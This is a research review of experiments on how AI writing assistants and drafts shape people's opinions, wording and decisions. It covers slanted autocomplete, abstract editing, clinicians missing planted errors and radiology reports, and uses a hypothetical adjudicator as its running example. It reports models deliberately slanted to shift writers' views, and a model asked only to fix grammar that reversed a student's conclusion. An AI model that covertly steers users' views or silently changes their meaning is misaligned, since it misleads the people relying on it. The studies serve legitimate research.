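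The second experiment filled the gap in the earlier design by asking 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. The delay gave them time to forget their exact answers, so they were less likely to repeat them just to be consistent. Each participant then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned conservative on some topics and liberal on others. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant who typed "In my view," after which the model added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment.

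Dolan reports that people with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards the model's, while people without it did not. This is stronger evidence of attitude shift than the 2023 result because it doesn't depend on people remembering their earlier views. It also suggests that the effect extends to topics people feel strongly about, although the average across four topics could include a topic on which nobody moved.

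Most participants again failed to notice. Science News puts the share who called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced" at roughly three-quarters.

### Reading the arguments without the assistant

The group that read a list of arguments was included to test whether the assistant influenced people only by giving them new information. If so, reading the arguments should have changed their views about as much as writing with the assistant did. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that the assistant had a stronger influence than the same suggestions presented as static text. They conclude that part of the influence comes from people putting the model's views into their own writing.

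The first half of this seems right. Both groups had access to the information in the suggestions, so that information cannot explain the whole effect. The second half is less certain, because the groups differed in other ways. One group read a list of arguments once, before writing, while the other saw arguments one at a time, while they were looking for something to say, and in words that fitted the sentence they had started. Any of these differences could have made the assistant more persuasive, even for someone who never used its words.

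Dolan reports that about 30% of the participants who had the assistant in the experiment on testing accepted no suggestions, and that their attitudes shifted too. Science News also reports a shift among people who accepted nothing. Williams-Ceci's wording in the interview is a little less precise: "attitudes shifted even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". This could mean that these participants shifted when analyzed separately, or only that the average shifted with them included.

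The average shift of nearly half a point doesn't show whether the 30% who accepted no suggestions moved. If they hadn't, the other 70% would have had to move by nearly 0.7 points, which is possible. Even a separate result for the 30% would be hard to interpret, because they chose not to accept anything and so may have differed from the control group in other ways, such as how much they already agreed with the model or how much they liked to write. A better test would show suggestions to a randomly chosen group of people who cannot accept them.

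If exposure alone is enough to influence a writer, a referee who deletes the whole draft and writes her own ruling could still be following it. Bhat and colleagues' interviews make this plausible, since people described rejecting suggestions and then writing about them anyway. But there is considerably stronger evidence for influence on people who accept some of the model's text.

### Warnings before and after

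In the experiment on four political topics, the researchers also told some people about the model's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University and one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier preprint on the same two experiments, also reports that warnings did not reduce the effect.

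Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had expected the warnings to work, partly because similar measures had helped people resist misinformation. They may have failed because people need to know which sentence to distrust. A writer who is warned that an assistant is biased still doesn't know whether its point about the Eighth Amendment is a bad one, and the point may seem reasonable to her. The warning given afterwards had a further disadvantage, because the writer had already made the argument in her own essay.

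The experiment makes it unlikely that a warning removes most of the shift, but it is not precise enough to show that warnings are useless. If the 1,097 participants were split evenly among four groups (no assistant, an assistant without a warning, and an assistant with each of the two kinds of warning), each group had about 274 people. A simple comparison between two groups of that size has a margin of error of about 0.17 standard deviations. Accounting for people's earlier opinions would have narrowed this somewhat, but a warning that removed a quarter of the shift could still have gone undetected.

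It also tested only one kind of warning, similar to telling a referee that drafts are sometimes biased. A warning that a particular draft does not mention the claimant's testimony is different, because it gives the referee something to check.

### An experiment that ended in a decision

*Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026) tested a task closer to a ruling than giving opinions on the death penalty, because participants judged individual people. The 672 participants read the résumés of two applicants for a financial analyst job, Jennifer and John, who had matching grades and qualifications. They then wrote an evaluation of about 150 words on each applicant, with suggestions from GPT-4o, and chose one to hire.

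The suggestions about John were always neutral. For Jennifer, one group got words stereotypically associated with men, such as "confident" or "competitive", another got words stereotypically associated with women, such as "friendly", and a third got neutral words. The model did not recommend anyone. It also followed the direction of the writer's sentence, so when a writer criticized Jennifer, it suggested a criticism.

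The suggestions clearly influenced the wording. Participants accepted about three-quarters of them, and about 40% of the words in the finished evaluations came from the model. The evaluations of Jennifer used more words about competence when the model supplied such words, and likewise for warmth.

The hiring decisions barely changed. Among people who saw the "confident" suggestions, 44.6% chose Jennifer, compared with 41.5% of those who saw neutral suggestions and 39.7% of those who saw "friendly" ones. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.49). The gap between the "confident" and "friendly" groups is about 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −4 to 14. An effect of a few points is still possible, but one as large as the 21 points in the invented experiment with draft rulings is unlikely.

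Other answers differed more between groups. When asked whom they would trust to lead a difficult project, 98 people in the "confident" group chose Jennifer, compared with 75 in the "friendly" group. Liu and colleagues also report that the "confident" suggestions closed the salary gap, but this result is weaker than it sounds. On average, people offered Jennifer $984 less than John after seeing neutral suggestions and $356 less after seeing "confident" ones. The first gap was statistically significant and the second was not, but that does not show that the two gaps differ. The gap was also smaller with "friendly" suggestions ($671) than with neutral ones, although it should have been larger if the theory were right.

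Liu and colleagues suggest that salaries are easier to shift than hiring decisions because an employer can raise Jennifer's salary without lowering John's, while hiring her means rejecting him. Similarly, Brewer and colleagues found that anchors moved doctors' estimates of risk but not their choice of treatment. A yes-or-no decision may be harder to shift than a number because a small change in someone's view changes the decision only if they were already close to choosing the other option.

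This is only mildly reassuring for draft rulings, because the suggestions described Jennifer and left the choice open, while a draft ruling states an outcome and argues for it. The experiment also shows how a model's influence on a text could affect a later decision. The résumés disappeared from the screen before participants started writing, and when they later rated the candidates, they could see their own evaluations, written partly in the model's words. A referee who returns to a file after a week might likewise reread the draft's findings instead of the exhibits.

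### Which explanations fit

These experiments weaken the simple explanation that people were influenced mainly because they wanted to save effort. If that were true, the influence should have nearly disappeared among those who took their time, and it did not. The assistants also saved little time. Bhat and colleagues found that people took about 250 seconds with an assistant and 269 without one, even though about 31% of the assisted text came from the model. But some interviewees said that judging a sentence was less work than thinking of one, so people may have saved mental effort without finishing much sooner.

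New information explains at most part of the effect, since reading the same arguments moved people less than co-writing did. It is harder to tell how much deference contributed. Most people thought the assistant knowledgeable. One interviewee found its sentences so polished that a learned person might have written them, and after a few sentences began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end. But a warning about bias should have made people defer less, and it had no visible effect. People can think a source is both biased and well informed, so the warning may not have addressed the reason they deferred.

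Williams-Ceci named three possible explanations in the interview and said that the experiments were not designed to distinguish between them. People may adjust their stated opinion to match what they have written, to avoid the discomfort of contradicting themselves. They may infer their opinion from what they have written (self-perception). Or the model's arguments may be easier to recall when people are asked for their opinion in the survey.

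The third explanation seems to fit somewhat better than the other two. It can account for a shift in people who accepted no suggestions, if they did shift, and it agrees with the changes in topic that Bhat and colleagues found. The other two require people to have written something that leaned the model's way, though possibly in their own words. The best guess is that suggestions mostly influence what people think about while they write, and that writing those thoughts down adds to the effect. An experiment that let some people only see suggestions and others use them would help show how much each part contributes.

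### Limits of the evidence

The research comes from a small group. Jakesch, Bhat, Zalmanson and Naaman worked on both the 2023 and the 2026 experiments. *Reactive Writers* reuses the 2023 data, so it is not a replication. The 2026 experiments repeat the main finding with different topics and models, and preregistration makes it less likely that the researchers chose their analysis to suit the result. An independent test by Liu and colleagues at the University of Chicago gives clearer evidence of influence on wording than on decisions.

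The models in these experiments (GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) also predate the systems available to courts and agencies in late 2026. Newer models probably write more convincingly, which could increase their influence. But people may also have become more familiar with machine-written text and more suspicious of it, so the influence could now be stronger or weaker.

Participants were members of the public who earned a few dollars for a short task ($1.50 for about six minutes in 2023), and what they wrote had no consequences for anyone. They had no file to check and no duty to give reasons. The questions had no right answer, and a person who turns against the death penalty after reading a good argument has not made an error, so the experiments cannot show whether participants' opinions got better or worse.

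Researchers also deliberately slanted the models, much more heavily than most products would be. This matters less for draft rulings because, although a drafting tool may be balanced over a thousand cases, each draft still argues for one outcome. The referee who opens the warehouse worker's file sees only the case for denial. Models can also influence writers without a deliberate slant. In an experiment with 118 people from India and the United States, suggestions from a "Western-centric" model led Indian participants to adopt Western writing styles, according to an abstract on the repository page for the earlier preprint.

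Finally, the researchers measured attitudes once, soon after the writing. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their experiment was probably temporary, and Dolan notes that nobody knows whether the 2026 shifts lasted for weeks or would grow with repeated use. How long a shift lasts hardly matters for a single ruling, since the referee signs while the draft is fresh in her mind, but it matters more for her later cases. A change in her view of what counts as proper notice that lasts only an afternoon affects a handful of claimants, but small shifts that add up every day could change how she decides cases even when she isn't using the assistant.

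## Studies of people editing complete AI drafts

In other studies, people revise a complete AI draft, which is closer to a referee's task than the co-writing experiments are. None of these studies involves rulings, but they show how much editors change and what kinds of changes they make.

### How much people change

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* reports an experiment in which 297 people each edited three research paper abstracts. Most were students, and all had some background in computer science. The researchers took 45 papers from 2024 conferences and had GPT-4o write a second abstract for each from extracts of the paper. Some participants edited the published human abstracts and others edited the AI ones. In each group, the researchers told only about half the participants where the text came from. Everyone saw the extracts beside the abstract.

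Participants earned $15. The researchers picked one of each participant's abstracts at random and paid another $15 if at least two of three reviewers accepted it. The reviewers compared the abstract with the published original and did not know whether a person or a model had written the starting text. The bonus gave participants a reason to care about the result, which people writing opinion posts for a flat fee mostly lacked.

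The researchers measured editing as the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the starting text into the final one. By this measure, changing "affirmed" to "reversed" in a ruling counts as five edits.

| Starting abstract | Told the source? | Average characters changed | Share that reviewers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | 310 | 73.0% |
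| Human | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

When people didn't know the source, they edited AI abstracts less than human ones. The gap was only about a fifth of a standard deviation, because some people edited heavily and others hardly at all. People with doctorates, a minority of the sample, instead edited the AI abstracts more. This is mildly encouraging for adjudicators, who are also experts in the kind of text they revise.

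Readability explains some of the gap. Participants rated the AI abstracts 73 out of 100 for readability and the human ones 68. They edited a text less if they found it more readable, whether a person or AI had written it. But the researchers asked for these ratings after the editing, so some people may have called a text readable because they had left it alone. Among people who edited unlabelled AI abstracts, readability no longer predicted editing once the researchers accounted for how likely people thought the original text was to be accepted. A readable draft may make editors confident that it is good enough. That would be a problem for rulings, since a model can write a clear finding that the case file contradicts.

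Telling people that a person had written the abstract reduced their edits by 62 characters. Telling them that AI had written it reduced their edits by 35 characters, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The paper concludes that disclosure led to heavier editing of AI abstracts, but on average disclosure reduced editing. An agency should therefore not expect an "AI-drafted" label to make its referees edit more.

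The reviewers accepted about the same share of abstracts in all four groups. The rate was highest for AI abstracts whose editors knew the source, but the difference from unlabelled AI abstracts may be due to chance (p = 0.08). The AI drafts were decent summaries of work that had already passed peer review, so the experiment mainly measured how willing people were to revise a good text and could not show whether they would have caught problems in a poor draft.

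### Whether the edits go beyond the surface

Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, used the keystroke records from the same experiment to study what kinds of edits people made. Their findings add detail but are not independent confirmation. They dropped 22 editing sessions in which participants seemed to have used AI, which left 869 sessions, and grouped the keystrokes into 3,941 bursts. A burst is a stretch of editing in one place without a long pause. Then they scored the text before and after editing on five qualities:

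- agency, or how clear it is who does what
- economy, which filler words and dense strings of nouns reduce
- structure, or how well the sentences are built
- coherence, or how well the sentences connect
- framing, or where the text places its context and its claims

Before editing, the AI abstracts scored higher than the human ones on agency and structure and lower on coherence. Editing made only two measurable changes to the AI abstracts, improving economy and worsening agency. Coherence and framing barely changed, and the original differences between AI and human abstracts remained. The first paper similarly found that a commercial AI detector still classified about four in five edited AI abstracts as machine-written.

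This suggests that editors mostly made surface changes, but with only 45 pairs of abstracts, the study could easily have missed a shift of less than about 0.4 standard deviations. Also, software calculates the study's "framing" score from where things appear in a text, and this score only partly overlaps with framing in a ruling. If a referee rewrote the statement of the issue to be about notice instead of the warning, the score might not change.

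Only 19% of editing bursts restructured the text. The rest replaced words or phrases (30%), added material (28%) or deleted it (23%). People with a master's degree or higher produced 37% of the data. Telling them that an abstract was AI-written lowered their share of restructuring by 16 percentage points and raised their share of replacement by 19. Telling them that a person had written it had roughly the opposite effect.

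Da Silva and colleagues attribute this to a stigma against AI text. People may also have been looking for words that sound like AI and replacing them. Either way, the label seems to have led experienced editors to focus on the wording. If referees react the same way, a label could lead them to remove mechanical-sounding phrases but leave the order of the facts unchanged.

Editors also tended to improve the weakest passages and worsen the strongest ones. Part of this is statistical, because almost any change to an unusually good passage will lower its score. But the pattern also fits the idea that people respond to flaws they can see, which is a poor way to notice that a fact is missing.

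### Experts who kept most of a draft and doubled its length

Experts working together on a longer text made much larger changes. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 climate scientists who spent five weeks on a report about whether the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of ocean currents that carries heat north, could collapse. An assistant running on Google's Gemini models drafted an outline, which the scientists revised. The assistant then expanded the outline into a full draft, which the scientists worked on through dozens of versions. Several of the paper's co-authors work at Google DeepMind, and the 13 scientists are also co-authors.

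The researchers matched the sentences of the full draft with those of the final report and calculated two figures:

retention = draft sentences with a match in the final report ÷ all draft sentences = 123 ÷ 131 = 93.9%

share of new sentences = final sentences without a match in the draft ÷ all final sentences = 168 ÷ 288 = 58.3%

The scientists therefore kept almost everything and more than doubled the number of sentences. But two sentences count as a match if they express the same theme, even if they make different claims. For example, the draft said that scientists had reached a consensus that the circulation was weakening, while the matching sentence in the final report says that it "may have weakened". Elsewhere, the draft expressed medium confidence that the circulation had weakened since pre-industrial times, while the matching sentence expresses low confidence in attributing a long-term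 decline solely to human activity. By this standard, a referee could change "the claimant gave no proper notice" to "the claimant gave proper notice", reverse the draft's denial, and still have a retention of 100%.

The assistant wrote some of the 58.3% of the report that was new compared with the draft. Buck and colleagues treat the new sentences as the experts' work, but the scientists made about 80% of their revisions by giving instructions to the assistant. Gemini's own rough estimate is that AI contributed about a quarter of the content of the revisions.

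After the project, the scientists answered a survey that asked whether the draft had "anchored my thinking and narrowed the scope of evidence or perspectives I considered". Four agreed, three disagreed and six were neutral. This is weak evidence either way, because most participants in the co-writing experiments did not notice the influence on them. Buck and colleagues conclude that the draft did not limit the assessment, because the scientists added most of the content and the number of references nearly tripled during the main drafting phase. This is also weak evidence, because people can add a lot of material and still keep the framing they started with. The scientists' final outline kept the title of the assistant's outline and its first four section headings word for word, and 81 of the assistant's 82 outline sentences had a match in it.

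Still, those headings are an introduction, the physics, the evidence for a slowdown and the debate about a tipping point, and thirteen climate scientists might well have chosen something similar without help.

### What a retention figure can prove

High retention, like a low number of edits, can come from influence or from agreement. Buck and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group that wrote without a draft, and the abstract experiment had no such group either.

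Suppose a draft ruling makes 20 points and the referees who edit it keep 18 on average, a retention rate of 90%. Other referees decide the same file from scratch, and the experimenter counts how many of the draft's 20 points appear in their rulings. With the same 90% retention, the draft added about two points to each edited ruling if that count averages 16, and about ten if it averages 8.

A high retention figure is especially hard to interpret when the draft is general. Any report on this ocean circulation would mention that it carries heat north, so if the draft mentions it, the figure includes a sentence that the experts would have written anyway. A ruling would likewise include the dates of employment and the text of the misconduct rule whether or not they were in the draft. An agency that reported 90% retention might mostly be counting such passages.

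A draft can influence the sentences people add as well as the ones they keep, so retention is not an upper limit on influence. The scientists wrote many of their 168 new sentences under headings that the assistant had proposed, and a referee who rejects a draft's main argument may devote her ruling to answering it. True influence could therefore be higher or lower than the retention figure suggests.

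Researchers can learn from retention by comparing it between drafts, or between parts of a draft. If editors keep 90% of a draft's correct findings and 85% of its false ones, they are hardly telling the two apart. This comparison doesn't need a no-draft group, but someone must know which findings are false.

### Facts that the draft leaves out

Retention also does not measure what both the draft and the final text leave out. The climate project shows that experts can supply evidence that a draft lacks. The scientists added research, missing from the draft, on heat exchange between air and sea and on the water's temperature and salt content. This research suggests that the circulation has been more stable than previously thought. In the researchers' view, the draft had also understated the disagreement in the field. The assistant's first full draft had 26 references and the final report had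 67.

These were good conditions for finding omissions. Thirteen specialists could check one another's sections and search about 1,660 papers on the topic with their tool, while a referee usually works alone with one hearing record. The project's results also include only the omissions that the specialists found, because nobody counted the relevant studies missing from both the draft and the final report.

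The experiment with AI-written abstracts came close to testing whether editors add what a draft leaves out, because they could compare each draft with extracts from the paper. About 28% of the editing bursts added material, but the measures don't distinguish adding a missing result from adding a few extra words. A researcher could probably answer the question from the records by listing the main findings in each extract that the AI abstract left out, then counting how many editors added them.

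None of these studies removed a known fact from a draft and counted how many editors put it back. That experiment would also need a group that writes without a draft, because some editors may read the fact and think it irrelevant. Suppose 100 referees get a draft that leaves out the warehouse worker's text message, and 45 of them mention it in their rulings. If 85 of another 100 referees mention it when they write without a draft, the incomplete draft has kept it out of about 40 rulings in every 100. If only 50 do, the draft has made little difference.

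Until someone runs this experiment, the evidence is indirect. Co-writers wrote less about topics that their assistant did not raise, and people who edited abstracts mostly replaced, trimmed or extended phrases. Both findings suggest that omissions are harder to correct than mistakes, because an editor can see a false statement in the draft but has to go back to the file to find a missing one.

### When people choose how much the model writes

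Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, come closest to comparing an AI draft with a blank page. They asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Twenty-eight of the 55 used it little or only for information and advice, and 12 of these refused to let it write anything. The other 27 had it generate a large part of their essay.

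Another model then classified the essays as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among people who wrote alone. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that essays written this way do not convey people's real opinions.

The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how heavily to use it. Someone with no firm view about money and happiness has less to say, and may be more inclined to let a model write the essay. Suppose 30% of people would write a neutral essay on their own, which is about 16 of the 55 with access. If 14 of these 16 became heavy users, 52% of the heavy users' essays would be neutral, about 70% more than in the group without a model, even if the model had influenced nobody. This is an extreme case, because hardly any light users would then be neutral. The most likely explanation is a mixture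 of selection and influence. Comparing all 55 people with the 45 who had no access would avoid the selection problem, but would also dilute any effect.

Compared with people who wrote alone, heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with the result. A referee's satisfaction with a ruling is similarly weak evidence that it expresses her own judgment.

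The same paper also covers people who sign assessments in their professional work. Reviewers for ICLR, a machine learning conference, score papers and give written reasons. The researchers selected about 9,000 papers that each had one review that a detection tool had classified as human and another it had classified as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43 out of 10, compared with 4.13 for the human ones. The abstract gives this difference as a full point, but it is 0.3 points. The reviews differed more in their criteria. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, while AI-generated reviews were 136% more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the work.

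Each pair of reviews covers the same paper, so differences between papers can't explain this. Differences between reviewers might explain it, since people who delegate a review to a model may also be less careful or more lenient. But if the model did choose the criteria, this is framing in a setting fairly close to adjudication, because the signed review is based on different questions from those a human reviewer would have asked.

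### When the model revises what a person wrote

Abdulhai and colleagues also studied the reverse order, in which a person writes first and a model revises. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had revised after getting feedback from experts. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same feedback to three models, with instructions that ranged from correcting the grammar to expanding the essay. They then compared the models' revisions with the students'.

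The students made modest changes in varied directions, while the three models replaced far more of the vocabulary and all moved the essays in a similar direction. One student argued that the benefits of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so America was perhaps not ready for them. The researchers asked a Claude Haiku model to revise the grammar, and it wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. This reversed the student's reason and made the objection temporary. The researchers say that models frequently changed writers' conclusions, but their examples don't show how often.

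They also claim that models change the meaning even when asked for minimal edits. This is weaker than it sounds, because the "minimal" instruction was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which invites a full rewrite. Asking only for grammar corrections is a fairer test, and it led to smaller changes. Without the expert feedback, GPT-5 mini shifted the essays by about 0.05 on one measure of meaning under the grammar instruction, compared with 0.24 under the "minimal" one.

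Newer models also tend to edit more broadly than people do. Da Silva and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to edit the same stretches of the abstracts that people had edited. The models often made changes across whole sentences where a person had changed a phrase. Even when told to stay within a word or phrase, they made these sentence-wide changes more often than people did.

No person accepted or rejected any of these revisions, so they can't show how far a referee would follow a draft, but they are a useful comparison for the abstract experiment. The students had expert criticism and knew their text well, yet they kept most of their words. People seem to revise lightly as a rule, so light editing alone isn't a sign of special deference to machines.

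An agency could also adopt the reverse order, in which a referee writes a short decision allowing the warehouse worker's claim and asks a model to turn it into a full ruling. She would form her own judgment before the model wrote anything. The model might still soften her finding about the text message, or reverse one of her reasons as it did in the student's essay, and she might sign without noticing. But she would be comparing the ruling with a decision she had just made, which is easier than checking a draft she had no part in against the whole file.

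## Simulations in which clinicians correct faulty AI drafts

Medical studies have tested more directly than those above whether editors catch serious mistakes. Researchers give doctors AI drafts or advice containing known errors and count how many errors remain. Such tests are rare in law.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty replies

Many American patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and some hospitals use a language model to draft the doctor's reply. Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check these drafts in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025). They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to review and edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained a significant error:

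- a misspelt medication name
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study for clinicians, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. On average, physicians missed about two thirds of the four errors, and only one corrected them all. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, a news article about the study, adds that between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without edits.

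That is seven to nine physicians out of 20. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four physicians per faulty draft must have edited it without correcting the error. An agency that treated any edit as a sign of careful review would have counted them as careful reviewers.

In a survey after the task, 19 of the 20 physicians said the drafts were helpful, 18 trusted them, 15 considered them safe to use and 14 considered them accurate. These ratings are understandable, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no significant error, but physicians could only lower their ratings for errors they noticed. Biro and colleagues suggest that the good drafts may even have made the physicians less vigilant. That is plausible, but the study can't test it because every physician saw the same mixture of good and faulty drafts.

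### One error from draft to sent reply

In diabetic ketoacidosis, the body has too little insulin and breaks down fat for fuel, which makes the blood acidic. The condition needs emergency treatment, but it can cause vomiting and stomach pain, so it is easy to mistake for a stomach virus.

One message in the simulation described a child with textbook signs of the condition, but the draft reply gave generic information about stomach viruses. Every sentence in such a reply could be true as general advice. To correct it, a physician had to go back to the message, see that the signs pointed to something else, and replace the reply's main point.

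Medical Economics reports that only five of the 20 physicians flagged the mistake. The other 15 replies presumably still treated the illness as a stomach bug. At most nine physicians sent this draft unedited, so at least six edited it without fixing the mistake. If the patient had been real, the family would have received a reassuring message from their own doctor and might have kept the child at home.

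The warehouse worker's draft ruling has a similar flaw. Much of it is true, but it leaves out the fact that could change the outcome. The physicians had an easier task than the referee in one way, since the important facts were in a short message that came with the draft, while hers are spread across exhibits and testimony. But she heard the worker testify about his text message the day before, so she may remember it without opening the file.

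### Why the missed errors don't measure a draft effect

All 20 physicians worked from the same drafts, with no comparison group, so the study can't show how many of the missed errors the drafts caused. If six of the 20 would have mistaken the child's illness for a virus without the draft, the draft accounts for about nine of the 15 who missed it. If 13 would have made that mistake anyway, it accounts for about two.

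Doctors also make mistakes without AI. The systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large chest X-ray study in which evaluators noted missed findings in 18.5% of their ratings of AI reports and 17.8% of their ratings of radiologists' reports.

The drafts probably contributed more to some of the four errors than to others. Few physicians would have misspelled the medication the same way themselves, so the draft must have caused nearly all the misspellings that got through. But a physician who had not kept up with vaccination guidance might have given the outdated advice even without the draft. The two missed emergencies probably fall somewhere in between.

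The sample is also small. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 41% to 85%. In practice, physicians also don't have to start from the draft. Staff at one New York health system used only 19.4% of the AI drafts, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025).

### Replies edited from drafts and replies written from scratch

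An earlier simulation did record what physicians wrote without a draft. In 2023, for *The effect of using a large language model* (2024), Chen, Guevara and colleagues asked six radiation oncologists at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston to answer invented messages from cancer patients. Each physician answered 26 messages in the usual way, then edited GPT-4's replies to the same messages until they were acceptable to send. The physicians did not know who or what had written the drafts. The researchers planted no errors, so any mistakes in the drafts came from GPT-4.

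The replies physicians wrote alone averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The researchers also sorted the content of all three into ten categories. The edited replies showed no detectable difference in content from the drafts (p = 0.81) but differed clearly from the same physicians' own replies (p < 0.0001).

The drafts included more patient education, self-care advice and contingency plans than replies physicians wrote alone. They were less likely to tell patients to come in, urgently or otherwise, or to describe what the doctor would do next. In an invented example, a patient writes about a new rash after radiotherapy. A physician writing alone might say that she wants to see it tomorrow, while the draft might explain why skin reacts to radiation, suggest a cream and list the signs that should prompt a call.

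The physicians may have kept the educational parts of the drafts because they agreed with including the extra information. A physician who writes 34 words because she is busy might well be glad to send 160. This explains less well why the edited replies resembled the drafts so closely overall. If the physicians had consistently restored their own instructions to come in, the mix of content should have moved back towards that of their original replies. But p = 0.81 does not prove that the edited replies and the drafts had the same mix, and some physicians may have restored such instructions.

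This happened even though the participants had already answered the same messages, and committing to an answer first should have made them less likely to follow the draft. They also didn't know that an AI had written it, though some may have guessed, so trust in AI is unlikely to explain the result.

The drafts also made physicians more consistent with one another. Chen and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa:

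kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa averaged 0.10 for the replies physicians wrote alone and 0.52 for the ones they edited. If two physicians each tell half their patients to come in, they will agree 50% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.10 then means they agree in 55% of cases, and 0.52 means 76%. An agency might welcome this consistency among its referees, but agreement that comes from a shared draft is weak evidence of accuracy.

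The physicians judged the unedited draft to pose a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%) and a risk of death in one, mostly because it was wrong about how urgent the problem was. These counts include only the dangers the physicians noticed.

Models have improved since. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, had six clinicians rate replies to 51 messages without knowing their source. Replies from two systems built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.27 and 4.39 out of 5, compared with 2.95 for replies from Epic, which sells widely used medical records software. The clinicians also thought the higher-rated replies would need much less editing. Better drafts probably contain fewer errors, but clinicians may look less carefully for those that remain.

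### Radiologists correcting draft reports

A radiology report is closer to a ruling than a patient message is, because it records findings from evidence and ends with a conclusion. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra et al., 2024) describes a pilot study in which one certified radiologist and two radiologists in training each read 20 chest CT scans, some with an AI draft and some with the standard template, which describes a normal chest. GPT-4 produced the drafts by inserting findings from the original reports into this template, and was then instructed to add one to three errors, including false and missed findings, to half of them. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, whether or not it was correct.

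The median time per report fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the AI draft. An experienced radiologist checked the finished reports and found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report in those that began as AI drafts and 0.38 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Acosta and colleagues conclude that AI drafts can save time while maintaining accuracy, but the data are too thin to establish this. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.45 to 0.23 for the difference in errors per report, so the drafts could have increased errors by more than half. Four of the seven researchers work part-time for a radiology AI company, and one of them co-founded it.

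The result is still somewhat encouraging. An average of 0.27 errors per report comes to about eight errors across 30 reports. Around 15 of those reports should have begun with at least one planted error, so the readers fixed at least about half of the planted errors, unless some were too minor to count. They may have done better than the primary care physicians partly because a radiologist has to look at the scan to write any report at all.

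The comparison group also started from a kind of draft, a standard template that says the chest is normal. A reader who overlooks a nodule therefore signs a false statement whether she started from the template or the AI draft. Many agencies already use templates for common rulings, and comparing AI drafts with them would not show how much either influences the referee.

Other studies have found that drafts improve reports. In a prospective study, *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists either wrote their own chest X-ray reports or revised AI drafts. The quality scores averaged 4.36 for reports based on drafts and 4.12 for the others (95% CI for the difference 0.22 to 0.28). A senior radiologist then revised and finalised every report. This is good evidence that drafts can help less experienced staff, at least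 when somebody more senior checks the result. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists who could copy and edit AI reports took about 13 minutes per CT scan by their own estimates, compared with 26 without AI.

### Trials with wrong advice

In some trials, doctors receive a model's advice and then give their own answers instead of editing a draft. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to two equal groups and gave each physician six invented cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All of them could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which were error-free for one group and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

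Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages cover all six cases, although the two groups' advice differed in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the physicians with flawed advice were right in about 62% of the three cases where the advice was flawed, compared with about 90% for the other group. This gap resembles a draft effect. Because the trial had no unaided group, the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with any help from good advice.

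All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically, so the trial shows that training does not make physicians immune to wrong advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had it. Consulting the model was voluntary, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted it. A referee who finds a draft already in the file has less choice about whether to consult it.

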